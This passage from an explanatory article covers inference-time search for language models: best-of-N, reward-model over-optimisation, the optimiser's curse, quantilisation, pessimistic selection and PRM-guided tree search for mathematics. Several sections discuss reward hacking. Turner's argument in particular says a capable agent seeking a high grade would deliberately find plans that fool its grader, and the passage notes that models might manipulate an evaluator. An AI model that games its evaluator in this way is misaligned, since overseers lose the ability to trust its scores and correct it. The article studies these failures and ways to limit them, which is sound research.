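| Guanaco | Following instructions | 7.7% |

The larger models also had defects that the small ones lacked. LLaMA's most probable output often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's was a placeholder for "no output". When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. This fits the argument about noise, because when a question has one good answer, the probability isn't spread over many alternatives.

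Alpaca and Guanaco were trained on examples that always contained a full response, which probably explains most of their improvement over LLaMA. Current assistants have had far more training of this kind and may produce even fewer empty outputs, but these measurements only cover models of up to 7 billion parameters. A model that produces fewer empty outputs could also still copy or loop.

Yoshida and colleagues propose to keep searching for probable text, but only among texts with a desired property. Their version of beam search ranks each partial text by

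log P(text) + log P(property | text)

The first term is the language model's log-probability. The second comes from a classifier, a small network that estimates how likely the finished text is to have the property. In translation, the property was a particular length. An ordinary beam search forced to stop at that length often ends mid-sentence, while the classifier helps the guided search choose wording that will fit. With a beam of five and the human translation's length as the target, the guided search found the more probable text for 62.5% of sentences and the ordinary beam search for 26.4%. The guided search also scored higher on a learned measure of translation quality, 63.9 to 59.9, though BLEU was almost unchanged.

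For LLaMA-7B, the property was a good score from a reward model. Human raters preferred the guided answers in 55.0% of comparisons and those from ordinary beam search in 30.5%, with the rest tied. On prompts where ordinary beam search gave a non-empty answer, the reward model scored the guided answer higher 59.9% of the time and lower 19% of the time, so the gain did not come only from avoiding empty answers. The human ratings are better evidence than these scores, because the same reward model had labelled the classifier's training examples.

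In this experiment, much of the judgement about quality came from outside the language model. DeepMind's MCTS-based translation method relies more directly on outside judgement. Neither method has to treat an empty translation as good just because it is probable, but a learned measure of quality has its own errors, which a strong search can find.

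## Searching against a learned reward: why stronger selection finds errors

Developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. The comparisons can't cover everything a language model might write, so the reward model overrates some answers, and strong selection on its scores leads to over-optimisation.

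This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how the effect grows as a program selects more strongly among a language model's answers.

### A stand-in for human judgement

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would be very expensive, because they would have to judge the selected answers at every strength of selection. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. A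 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote the answers.

They then ran best-of-N with a proxy as the evaluator and checked the gold scores of the winners. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the winners for a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Answers sampled | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
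| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Selection picked the right answer from ten samples but a nonsensical one from thirty. In the last row, the gold model also rated the pothole above the sponge, which shows a weakness of the design. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

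Single prompts like this one give erratic results, but the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve. To plot it, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how strongly best-of-N selects, and they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For any answer, compare its probability under best-of-N with its probability under the model alone. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-N returns. It is at most

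log N − (N − 1) / N

using natural logarithms. A proof in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) reaches this bound through an integral that is easy to follow. Rank every answer the model could write by its score, and let u be the fraction that score lower than the winner. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of N lands at u with density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is therefore the average of log N + (N − 1) log u, and the average of log u is −1/N. The result is 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

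With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R fitted the curve

R = d × (α − β × d)

where the model's own answers average 0. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast errors eat into the gain. Quality peaks at d = α / 2β and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at about 150 samples with a score of 1.00. It would still be 0.95 at 1,000 samples and would fall to 0.66 at 60,000. Best-of-N gets worse slowly because each further step in d takes many more samples. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from results for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it successfully at 60,000.

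### Better evaluators and more data

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantially better proxy.

The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the smaller one and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested answer-writing models of only two sizes, but these results suggest that the safe amount of selection depends mainly on the evaluator.

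Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to measure how much additional data helps. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold score each reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since the 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Both curves fitted far better than one based on √M.

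### The optimiser's curse

Minimax and best-of-N can both select a candidate because its score is too high, even when the evaluator has no systematic fault. Suppose N answers are equally good, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. On average, the highest score is too high by about 1.5 with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. This overestimate grows roughly as √(2 log N), so doubling it from 2.5 to 5 would take about two million candidates.

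*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this bias the optimiser's curse, citing Smith and Winkler (2006). It follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The same problem arises in auctions where bidders estimate an item's value, since the highest bidder has probably overestimated it.

An overestimate can be harmless. In the example, the candidates are all equally good, so nothing is lost by choosing the winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates the bias in the winner's estimate from regret, the loss from choosing a worse option. The bias does harm when a program uses the score for a further decision, such as whether an answer is good enough to stop searching. A tree search makes such decisions constantly, because it uses scores to choose where to look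 next.

Suppose that quality also varies between answers, with standard deviation 1. Half of the variance in scores then comes from quality and half from error, so an answer's expected quality is half its score, with both measured from the average answer. The best-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of 3.5 and an expected quality of 1.8. With 1,000 candidates, these rise to 4.6 and 2.3. With a perfect evaluator, the expected quality would be 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000, so the errors reduce the gain by about 30% in both cases. Expected quality still rises with every increase in N.

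In general, if the errors are normal and independent of quality, the share of the score that reflects quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of error, gold scores would never fall as proxy scores rose. Gold scores fell in their experiment, so another kind of error must have contributed.

### Errors that cancel the gain

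Even random errors can cancel the gain if a few of them are enormous. Normal errors have light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. The largest of 1,000 such errors exceeds the next by only about 0.3 on average, so a difference of 1 in quality can still decide which answer wins. If the chance of an error above t is instead 1/t, which is a heavy tail, the largest of 1,000 errors is typically more than 1,000 and exceeds the next by hundreds. Quality then has almost no influence on which answer wins, so the winner is on average hardly better than a random one.

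Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed this difference for models trained on a reward with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. With light-tailed error, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true quality. With heavy-tailed error, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while their true quality is no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they caution that future rewards may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

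Light-tailed errors can still cause failure, because a modest error can be enough if it consistently favours bad answers. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason their gold scores fell. As selection gets stronger, the winning answers become less like those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores become less reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy would learn to reward length, and strong selection would then find answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

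"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the slower initial rise of gold scores, compared with proxy scores, to random error. It attributes β, the coefficient that lowers gold scores as optimization increases, mostly to failures outside the training data. Larger proxy reward models have a smaller β, which fits this interpretation, but the experiment did not vary the two kinds of error separately.

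Averaging in MCTS reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the evaluator overrates a whole class of bad texts, just as it didn't help KataGo with ring-shaped groups.

### Why selecting at every step goes further

Best-of-N can return an answer only if the model produces it in one of N attempts, so it can make an answer at most N times as probable as it is in a single attempt. If the evaluator scores one in a million of the model's answers far too highly, best-of-1,000 returns such an answer for at most one prompt in a thousand.

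A search that selects at every step has a much looser limit. Suppose an answer has 16 steps, and a program samples ten versions of each step and continues from the one with the highest score. It generates about as much text as best-of-10, but each step can become up to ten times as probable, so the whole answer can become up to 10^16 times as probable. The KL divergences of the steps add up to about 16 × 1.4, or 22. Best-of-N would need about 15 billion complete answers to reach the same divergence.

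Step-by-step search can reach texts that the language model would almost never write on its own, which lets it solve problems that best-of-N cannot. But the evaluator may have been trained on few such texts, so it may score them wrongly. Searches that use a process reward model to guide mathematical working face this risk at every step.

A result can have a large KL divergence and still be good. Gao and colleagues also used their proxies for reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model toward higher-scoring answers. This produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N did, yet reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. In tree search, KL divergence measures how far the program can get from familiar text, but the damage depends on how the evaluator scores the texts the program reaches.

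### Turner's argument against maximising a grader

Best-of-N finds a reward model's errors by chance. Alex Turner, who writes about AI alignment, argues that a capable agent would look for them deliberately if its goal were a high score. He considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the actor aims only for the highest grade, a plan that fools the grader serves that aim as well as a good plan does, and often better.

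His main example is a child who cares only about what his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. At first he acts like a child who values hard work and good behaviour for their own sake. As he learns more about her judgement, he finds ways to raise his rating that have nothing to do with school, such as spending time near a teacher she has a crush on. The smarter he gets, the more flaws he finds in her judgement, and the less his rating depends on working hard.

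Turner thinks this would happen even with a simple goal, such as making diamonds, if the agent could choose among enough long and varied plans, because the grader would score at least one of them far too highly. But he accepts that developers might use a grader in training to produce a system that values the intended result itself. He also expects little harm in everyday decisions, where a person compares a few options and makes small errors about each.

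*Proposal*, a post on an online forum, describes an agent close to the kind that Turner criticises. A language model simulates a conversation with a user and predicts the user's final score. MCTS looks for the messages that lead to the highest predicted score. Each move adds a symbol to a compressed message. The code gives likely messages short forms, so even random moves produce ordinary text. The post suggests that such an agent would be easier to study because its goal is explicit. Turner's argument implies that the search would also find conversations for which the model wrongly predicts a high score. One commenter replied that ordinary training on human feedback already does something similar, by using an "improbability budget" at each step to steer toward higher reward.

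A common reply to Turner is that checking a plan is easier than producing one, so developers could keep the grader ahead of the actor by improving both together. Turner answers that checking is no longer easier when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit it. Another reply is to accept any plan that scores above a high threshold instead of demanding the best, but Turner answers that many bad plans might also pass.

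Gao and colleagues' results support part of Turner's argument. Selection found answers that the proxy overrated, even though the model had no information about how the proxy worked. But larger proxies allowed more improvement before quality fell, which suggests that a good evaluator can safely guide a limited search. Gao and colleagues did not test Turner's stronger claim, which concerns agents that can work out a grader's flaws, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of manipulating an evaluator.

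The argument is also weaker when the evaluator is exact. Lean, for example, leaves a search little to exploit apart from badly stated theorems.

### Stopping before quality falls

The simplest remedy is to select less strongly, but this requires knowing roughly where quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding that peak. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, and calculates the N at which further selection stops helping. The true scores can come from a stronger reward model that is too slow for regular use, because developers need them only once, for calibration. The calculated N is only as reliable as that stronger model.

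HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0, every answer is equally likely to be picked. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. If two answers' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at λ = 1 and about 150 times as likely at λ = 5.

To test this, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and used a proxy that matched true quality except at the top of its range, where higher scores meant worse answers. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 samples onward. This is plausible, since a set of 50 has a 92% chance of including an answer from the top 5%. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on comparisons with 25%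 label noise. Where quality fell, tuning λ avoided the drop. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem stating that, as N increases, average true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, which would let a developer stop at the first decline. But the theorem as stated doesn't restrict how true quality varies with proxy score, and a simple example contradicts it. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 40th and 60th percentiles by proxy score and those in the top 1%. The selected answer is good 21% of the time with one sample, 22% with the best of two, 10% with the best of ten and 63% with the best of 100, so quality rises, falls and rises again.

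For best-of-N, the theorem holds if quality has a single peak as the proxy score rises, as it did in the 60,000-answer test. A developer who can't assume this should check larger values of N before deciding where to stop.

Aouad and colleagues connect the stopping point to the amount of training data. In their mathematical model, the largest useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For best-of-N, the useful number of samples therefore grows at a rate between √M and M, so a hundred times as much data would justify between 10 and 100 times as many samples. The model assumes normally distributed quality, so it is better suited to scaling up a sample budget that already works than to choosing an initial one.

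### Penalties and fresh labels

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping early. They note that this result may depend on their training settings. Kwa and colleagues also conclude from their analysis that no KL penalty reliably protects against heavy-tailed error, because the model can gain enormous reward from a few extreme outputs while staying close to its starting point.

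Developers can also collect human comparisons of the answers the search newly selects and train a new reward model on them, which targets failures outside the original training data. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, the final gold score is higher by β × d × log k than with one reward model throughout. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

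### Pessimistic scores

A pessimistic evaluator lowers scores that have little evidence behind them. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple rule of this kind for options whose estimates differ in reliability. The rule subtracts c × σ from each estimate, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error and c sets the degree of caution.

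Suppose answer A has a score of 2.0 with an error of σ = 0.5, and answer B has a score of 2.5 with σ = 2. Choosing the higher score selects B. Subtracting cσ from each score, with c = 0.5, gives 1.75 for A and 1.5 for B, which selects A. If quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected quality is 1.6 for A and only 0.5 for B. But a reward model usually gives a score without a reliable σ, and if σ is the same for every answer, the subtraction doesn't change the ranking.

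Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a pessimistic method that does not need a separate error estimate for each answer. They start from the reward model's root-mean-square error ε on the language model's own answers. Best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as probable, so it can multiply the average squared error by up to N and raise the root-mean-square error on winning answers to as much as ε√N. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, this limit is 0.5 at 100 samples and 1 at 400, where the scores may be worthless. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss from best-of-N grows at about this rate.

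InferenceTimePessimism samples N answers and calculates a threshold from their scores. It then draws an answer at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score is above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, an answer with a score of 1.0 is four times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.7, and answers below 0.6 are never chosen. A separate setting limits how much more probable any answer can become, however many samples the method draws, so a larger search budget no longer makes selection stronger.

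Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, using Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini to write the answers. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy relative to the model alone, with a budget of 8,192 samples per problem.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
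| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented a loss of accuracy with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two strongest, so a better reward model helped far more than a better selection rule. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best caution setting but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 samples. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy at first, but larger sample budgets reduced it. On harder mathematics and multiple-choice questions, many differences were not statistically significant.

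### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks an output at random from the top fraction q by score instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. No output can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the model, so picking from the top 1% limits the increase to 100 times, the same limit as best-of-100. If scores are normally distributed, the average score is also similar, at 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for quantilisation and 2.5 for best-of-100.

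Quantilisation picks at random from a fixed top fraction of the sampled answers, so a larger sample makes the ranking more precise without making selection stronger. Suppose the evaluator wrongly gives a top score to one answer in a million. Best-of-10,000 returns such an answer about once in 100 prompts, while picking at random from the top 100 of 10,000 answers returns one about once in 10,000 prompts. Quantilisation doesn't give this protection when such errors are common, because if the evaluator wrongly gives top scores to 1% of answers, they can fill the entire top 1%.

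Turner objects that someone still has to choose the starting distribution and the fraction. If the starting distribution gives all possible plans equal probability, most plans in the top fraction may exploit the grader. A language model is a better starting distribution for text because most of what it writes is ordinary. The protection still depends on how rarely the model produces harmful text that scores well.

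If a tree search picks from the top 1% at each of 16 steps, the limits of 100 multiply, and the complete text can become up to 10^32 times as probable. To keep the overall limit at 100, the program has to rank complete texts instead and give up the step-by-step selection that makes tree search powerful.

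## Step-by-step mathematics: tree search guided by a learned scorer

Developers usually know the final answers to the mathematics problems they use to train a language model, so a program can check the model's results. When a user asks a new question, the program has no known answer to check against, and no tool like Lean to check whether each line of working is sound. Researchers have therefore trained evaluators to score unfinished solutions and used tree search to choose the next line based on those scores.

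### An AlphaZero-style search for written solutions

Wan, Feng and colleagues (2024) presented an early system of this kind, TS-LLM, in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*. Earlier methods such as Tree of Thoughts prompted a general-purpose model to judge its own steps, which works only if the model already knows enough about the subject. Wan and colleagues instead trained a value function on the task itself, and used the search both to choose outputs and to produce training data. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) reported in a workshop version of the paper that the method was effective even on trees 64 levels deep.

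In mathematics, an action is one line of working, and MCTS uses the PUCT rule to choose among the lines the model proposes. Ugadiarov and colleagues report that this method, with 5 to 15 rounds of search and about 500 tokens, clearly beat standard decoding.

Ugadiarov and colleagues rebuilt the system with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They first trained the model on worked solutions. At each of three stages of that training, the model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they kept 17 different ones. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. The value function learned to predict this reward from the lines written so far. If ten solutions to a problem share the same opening line and four reach the right answer, the best prediction after that line is 0.4.

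The labels don't require anyone to mark individual lines, but they are noisy. A false line counts as a success if a later error cancels it, and a sound line counts as a failure if the model makes a mistake afterwards. The scorer's predictions also depend on the model that wrote the solutions, so a promising approach gets a low value if that model usually fails to carry it out.

### Accuracy that falls as the budget grows

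Ugadiarov and colleagues then gave the search far more than 500 tokens. The table compares its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with that of ReSCALE, their repaired version of the search.

| Budget | Tokens generated | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

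The original search did worse with the largest budget than with the smallest. The drop from the medium to the large budget was steeper than on the Game of 24. Larger budgets also allowed wider and deeper trees, so the extra rounds may not be the only cause of the decline.

At the root, ReSCALE gives each candidate line a starting score of

log p + g

where p is the candidate's prior probability and g is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. A program can produce such a number as −log(−log u), with u chosen at random between 0 and 1. Gumbel noise has a convenient property. If three candidates have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the highest total belongs to them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Keeping the top two totals therefore gives a random pair, drawn according to the priors, that never contains the same candidate twice.

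Sequential halving then narrows the candidates down to one. From the first elimination onwards, a candidate's score also includes

(50 + n) × v

where v is its average value so far and n is the number of visits to the most visited candidate. With n = 1, a difference of 0.1 in value is worth 5.1 points. That outweighs the 3.7 points between a prior of 0.8 and one of 0.02. The priors mostly decide which candidates enter the contest, and the values mostly decide which survive.

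Ugadiarov and colleagues tested the changes by removing them one at a time on GSM8K, with 50 rounds, up to 24 candidates per step and up to 16 steps. The full version scored 60.1%. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points when they went back from sequential halving to PUCT, and by 1.7 points when they removed the Gumbel noise. PUCT and sequential halving used the same value function, so its errors alone can't explain the original decline. PUCT had made their effect worse by spending most of the budget on a few candidates that looked good early.

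Search was still inefficient after this repair. Between its smallest and largest budgets, ReSCALE gained 3.3 points on GSM8K while using roughly ten times as many tokens. A better division of rounds can reduce wasted search, but the results are still limited by the information in the value function.

Tree search beat best-of-N in this experiment. Choosing the best of 32 answers with the same value function scored 53.4% and used about 3,500 tokens, while the smallest tree search scored higher with fewer tokens. Ugadiarov and colleagues did not test best-of-N at the larger budgets or try majority voting. Llama 2 was also weak by 2026 standards, and a small advantage from search at 55% accuracy may not carry over to a model that solves nearly every problem in the set.

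### Search as a source of training data

Tree search can also be useful during training, because its successful solutions can be used to train the next version of the model. The best-known example in mathematics is rStar-Math, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2025. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) group it with systems that use MCTS to find high-scoring solutions and then train both the language model and its PRM on them.

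In rStar-Math, the model writes each step as an explanation with a piece of Python code, and the search discards a step if its code fails to run. This catches some errors immediately, but not a step that adds two numbers when it should multiply them, because that code still runs. For such errors, the system relies on rollouts, which continue a partial solution to its end many times. A step gets a high value if the solutions passing through it often reach the right answer. The Microsoft team ran four rounds of this process, using search with each round's models to generate training data for the next. They reported that small models trained this way could rival OpenAI's o1-preview on competition problems.

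This is a strong case for search, and it follows the logic of AlphaGo Zero, in which a network learned from its own searches. But the best scores come from a retrained model that also searches when it answers, so they measure the whole system, and searching at answer time may account for only a small part of its value.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-MCTS*, give a formula for turning a finished search tree into labels for a PRM. It comes from an earlier system called ReST-MCTS*. The value of a solution after k steps is

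v(k) = max(v(k−1) + w(k), 0)

and the change made by step k is

w(k) = (1 − v(k−1)) / (m(k) + 1) × (1 − 2r(k))

Here m(k) is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach the right answer. The error mark r(k) is 0 if the step lies on a correct path in the tree and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose a problem takes four steps and the value starts at 0. After a correct first step, three remain, so the value rises by 1/4, to 0.25. After a correct second step, two remain, so it rises by 0.75/3, or 0.25 again. It reaches 1 after the fourth correct step. If the second step is instead a mistake that leaves three steps still to do, the value falls by 0.75/4, from 0.25 to about 0.06. These labels reward progress as well as correctness, so a true but useless remark scores lower than a step toward the answer.

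### Sharing what the branches find

In ordinary MCTS, one branch affects another only through visit counts and average values, so the model may try a substitution that has already failed in another branch. During the search, PRISM-MCTS, built by Cheng and colleagues, keeps one list of steps that the PRM scores above a threshold, as examples to reuse, and another of steps that score below a lower threshold, as errors to avoid. A language model condenses the lists, which then guide the writing of later steps in every branch.

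Cheng and colleagues compared the system with two other tree searches and three simpler methods. The simpler methods were zero-shot chain of thought, in which the model reasons with no examples in its prompt; ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions such as looking up information; and Search-o1, which lets the model retrieve documents while it reasons. MCTS-RAG combines tree search with document retrieval. The table shows their scores on the hardest problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

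| Method | MATH500, GPT-4.1-mini | AIME, GPT-4.1-mini | MATH500, Qwen3-30B | AIME, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 79.3 | 48.7 | 75.1 | 53.3 |
| ReAct | 79.1 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 50.0 |
| Search-o1 | 80.6 | 43.3 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| ReST-MCTS* | 70.9 | 20.0 | 77.6 | 20.0 |
| MCTS-RAG | 80.6 | 50.0 | 94.0 | 66.7 |
| PRISM-MCTS | 82.1 | 53.3 | 93.3 | 63.3 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, PRISM-MCTS came first on both sets, and with Qwen3-30B it came second to MCTS-RAG on both. The AIME has only 30 problems, and the two systems differed by one problem on it with each model. ReST-MCTS* scored 20% on the AIME with both models, far below the same models with plain chain of thought, so a badly matched tree search can greatly reduce accuracy.

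The evidence for PRISM-MCTS's efficiency is stronger than the evidence for its accuracy. On the AIME with Qwen3-30B, it explored an average of 2.4 solution paths, compared with 6.7 for MCTS-RAG, but these counts don't include the tokens used to score steps and condense the lists. When Cheng and colleagues removed both lists, the score on MATH500 with GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 82% to 77%, so the lists seem to help.

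The PRM may also have contributed knowledge of its own. Cheng and colleagues tested two evaluators on a fact-checking task: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, and a small Qwen model they had trained. The scores in their main comparison match those for Gemini. The small evaluator did about as well on that task but needed more paths. With GPT-4.1-mini, it needed 14.9, compared with 10.6 for Gemini. Cheng and colleagues did not compare PRISM-MCTS with best-of-N using the same evaluator, which would show whether the tree was necessary.

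### Tree search against best-of-N on 23 test sets

Cinquin and colleagues made this comparison using the same language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the same PRM, from the same family, throughout. They tested the pair on 23 problem sets, from primary-school arithmetic to the AIME. The table shows the average accuracy over the sets and the total number of tokens generated.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
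|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 answers | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8, scored at the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Greedy choice among 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 partial solutions | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

No tree search improved on best-of-8, although MCTS generated eleven times as many tokens. The differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS were not statistically significant. The greedy method was the only search in the table that generated fewer tokens than best-of-8, and its accuracy was slightly but significantly lower.

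One set lowers the MCTS average considerably. On the science questions of MMLU-STEM, MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%, a far larger gap than on any other set. Without that set, the averages would be 73.0% for MCTS and 72.6% for best-of-8. MCTS also did better on the hardest problems, solving 15 of the 60 in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, while best-of-8 solved 9. Search may therefore help on problems that the model rarely solves in one attempt, but six extra problems are weak evidence that it justifies so much more computation.

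Best-first search failed for a different reason, which is that it can continue from anywhere in the tree and so has to compare a promising first line with an almost finished answer. It reached a final answer only about half the time. A version that gave extra credit to longer partial solutions did little better, at 48.1%.

Cinquin and colleagues also tested whether the searches had missed the highest-scoring steps. They treated the choice of a step as a stopping problem, in which the program samples candidate steps one at a time and incurs a small penalty for each. It should continue as long as the expected improvement in the best score exceeds the penalty. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the best so far is 0.7. The next sample has a 30% chance of beating it, by 0.15 on average, so the expected improvement is 0.045. With a penalty of 0.05 the program stops, while with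 a penalty of 0.02 it continues until the best score reaches 0.8.

The distribution of scores is unknown, so the method estimates it from the samples already drawn. It scored 70.5% with a constant penalty and 71.4% with a penalty that rose during the search, both significantly below best-of-8. Drawing 20 candidates per step instead of 6 didn't help the greedy method either. Finding steps with higher PRM scores did not produce more right answers, as expected from the optimiser's curse when the evaluator is unreliable.

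### How well the PRM judges unfinished work

At least one of the eight sampled answers was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the PRM often failed to pick an available correct answer. This figure overstates the failure on multiple-choice questions, because eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time. But a gap also appears on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems, where 61.9% of problems had at least one correct answer among the eight and best-of-8 solved 48.4%.

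Cinquin and colleagues measured how closely the PRM's scores tracked the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on most datasets than on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM was trained on. Tree search has to make its most important choices early, when the scores are least informative, whereas best-of-N can wait for the final score. The MCTS in this study also scored only finished solutions, which helps explain both its relatively good results and its very high token use.

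Some of the decline with distance is unavoidable, because even a perfect evaluator can't predict which attempts the model will later get wrong. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time after one opening line and 40% after another, and the two lines are equally common. A perfect evaluator scores them 0.6 and 0.4, yet its scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with the final results. The fall from 0.5 to 0.37 therefore doesn't measure the PRM's errors. The better evidence against the PRM is that selecting on its early scores failed to raise accuracy.

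Chen, White and colleagues found in *When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) that tree search clearly beat re-ranking (choosing among finished answers, as best-of-N does) only when the evaluator was about 90% accurate.

Evaluators need such high accuracy because their errors compound over the steps of a solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, each step offers one good and one bad candidate, and a single bad choice ruins the solution. A greedy search with a 90% accurate evaluator makes all ten choices correctly only 35% of the time. With 95% accuracy it succeeds 60% of the time, and with 99% accuracy 90% of the time. Real searches do better because they keep several branches open and because most candidate steps are usually acceptable. The accuracy they need therefore depends on the task, and the 90% figure is more a warning about weak evaluators than a universal threshold.

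### What an equal comparison requires

A fair comparison needs the same language model and the same amount of computation. Snell, Lee and colleagues made an influential comparison of this kind in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can be More Effective than Scaling Parameters for Reasoning*. They found that the best method depended on problem difficulty and the compute budget. Beam search guided by a PRM worked better on harder problems and with small budgets, while best-of-N worked better on easier problems and with large budgets.

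The number of generated tokens is a better measure of a search's computation than the number of rounds or paths, because one round can require much more computation than another. But token counts leave out the evaluator. A network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic to read a token as to write one. If the evaluator reads every token once, it about doubles the total computation when it is as large as the language model, and multiplies it by about eleven when it is ten times as large. Best-of-N also has to run its evaluator, while majority voting has none and can use that computation to generate more answers.

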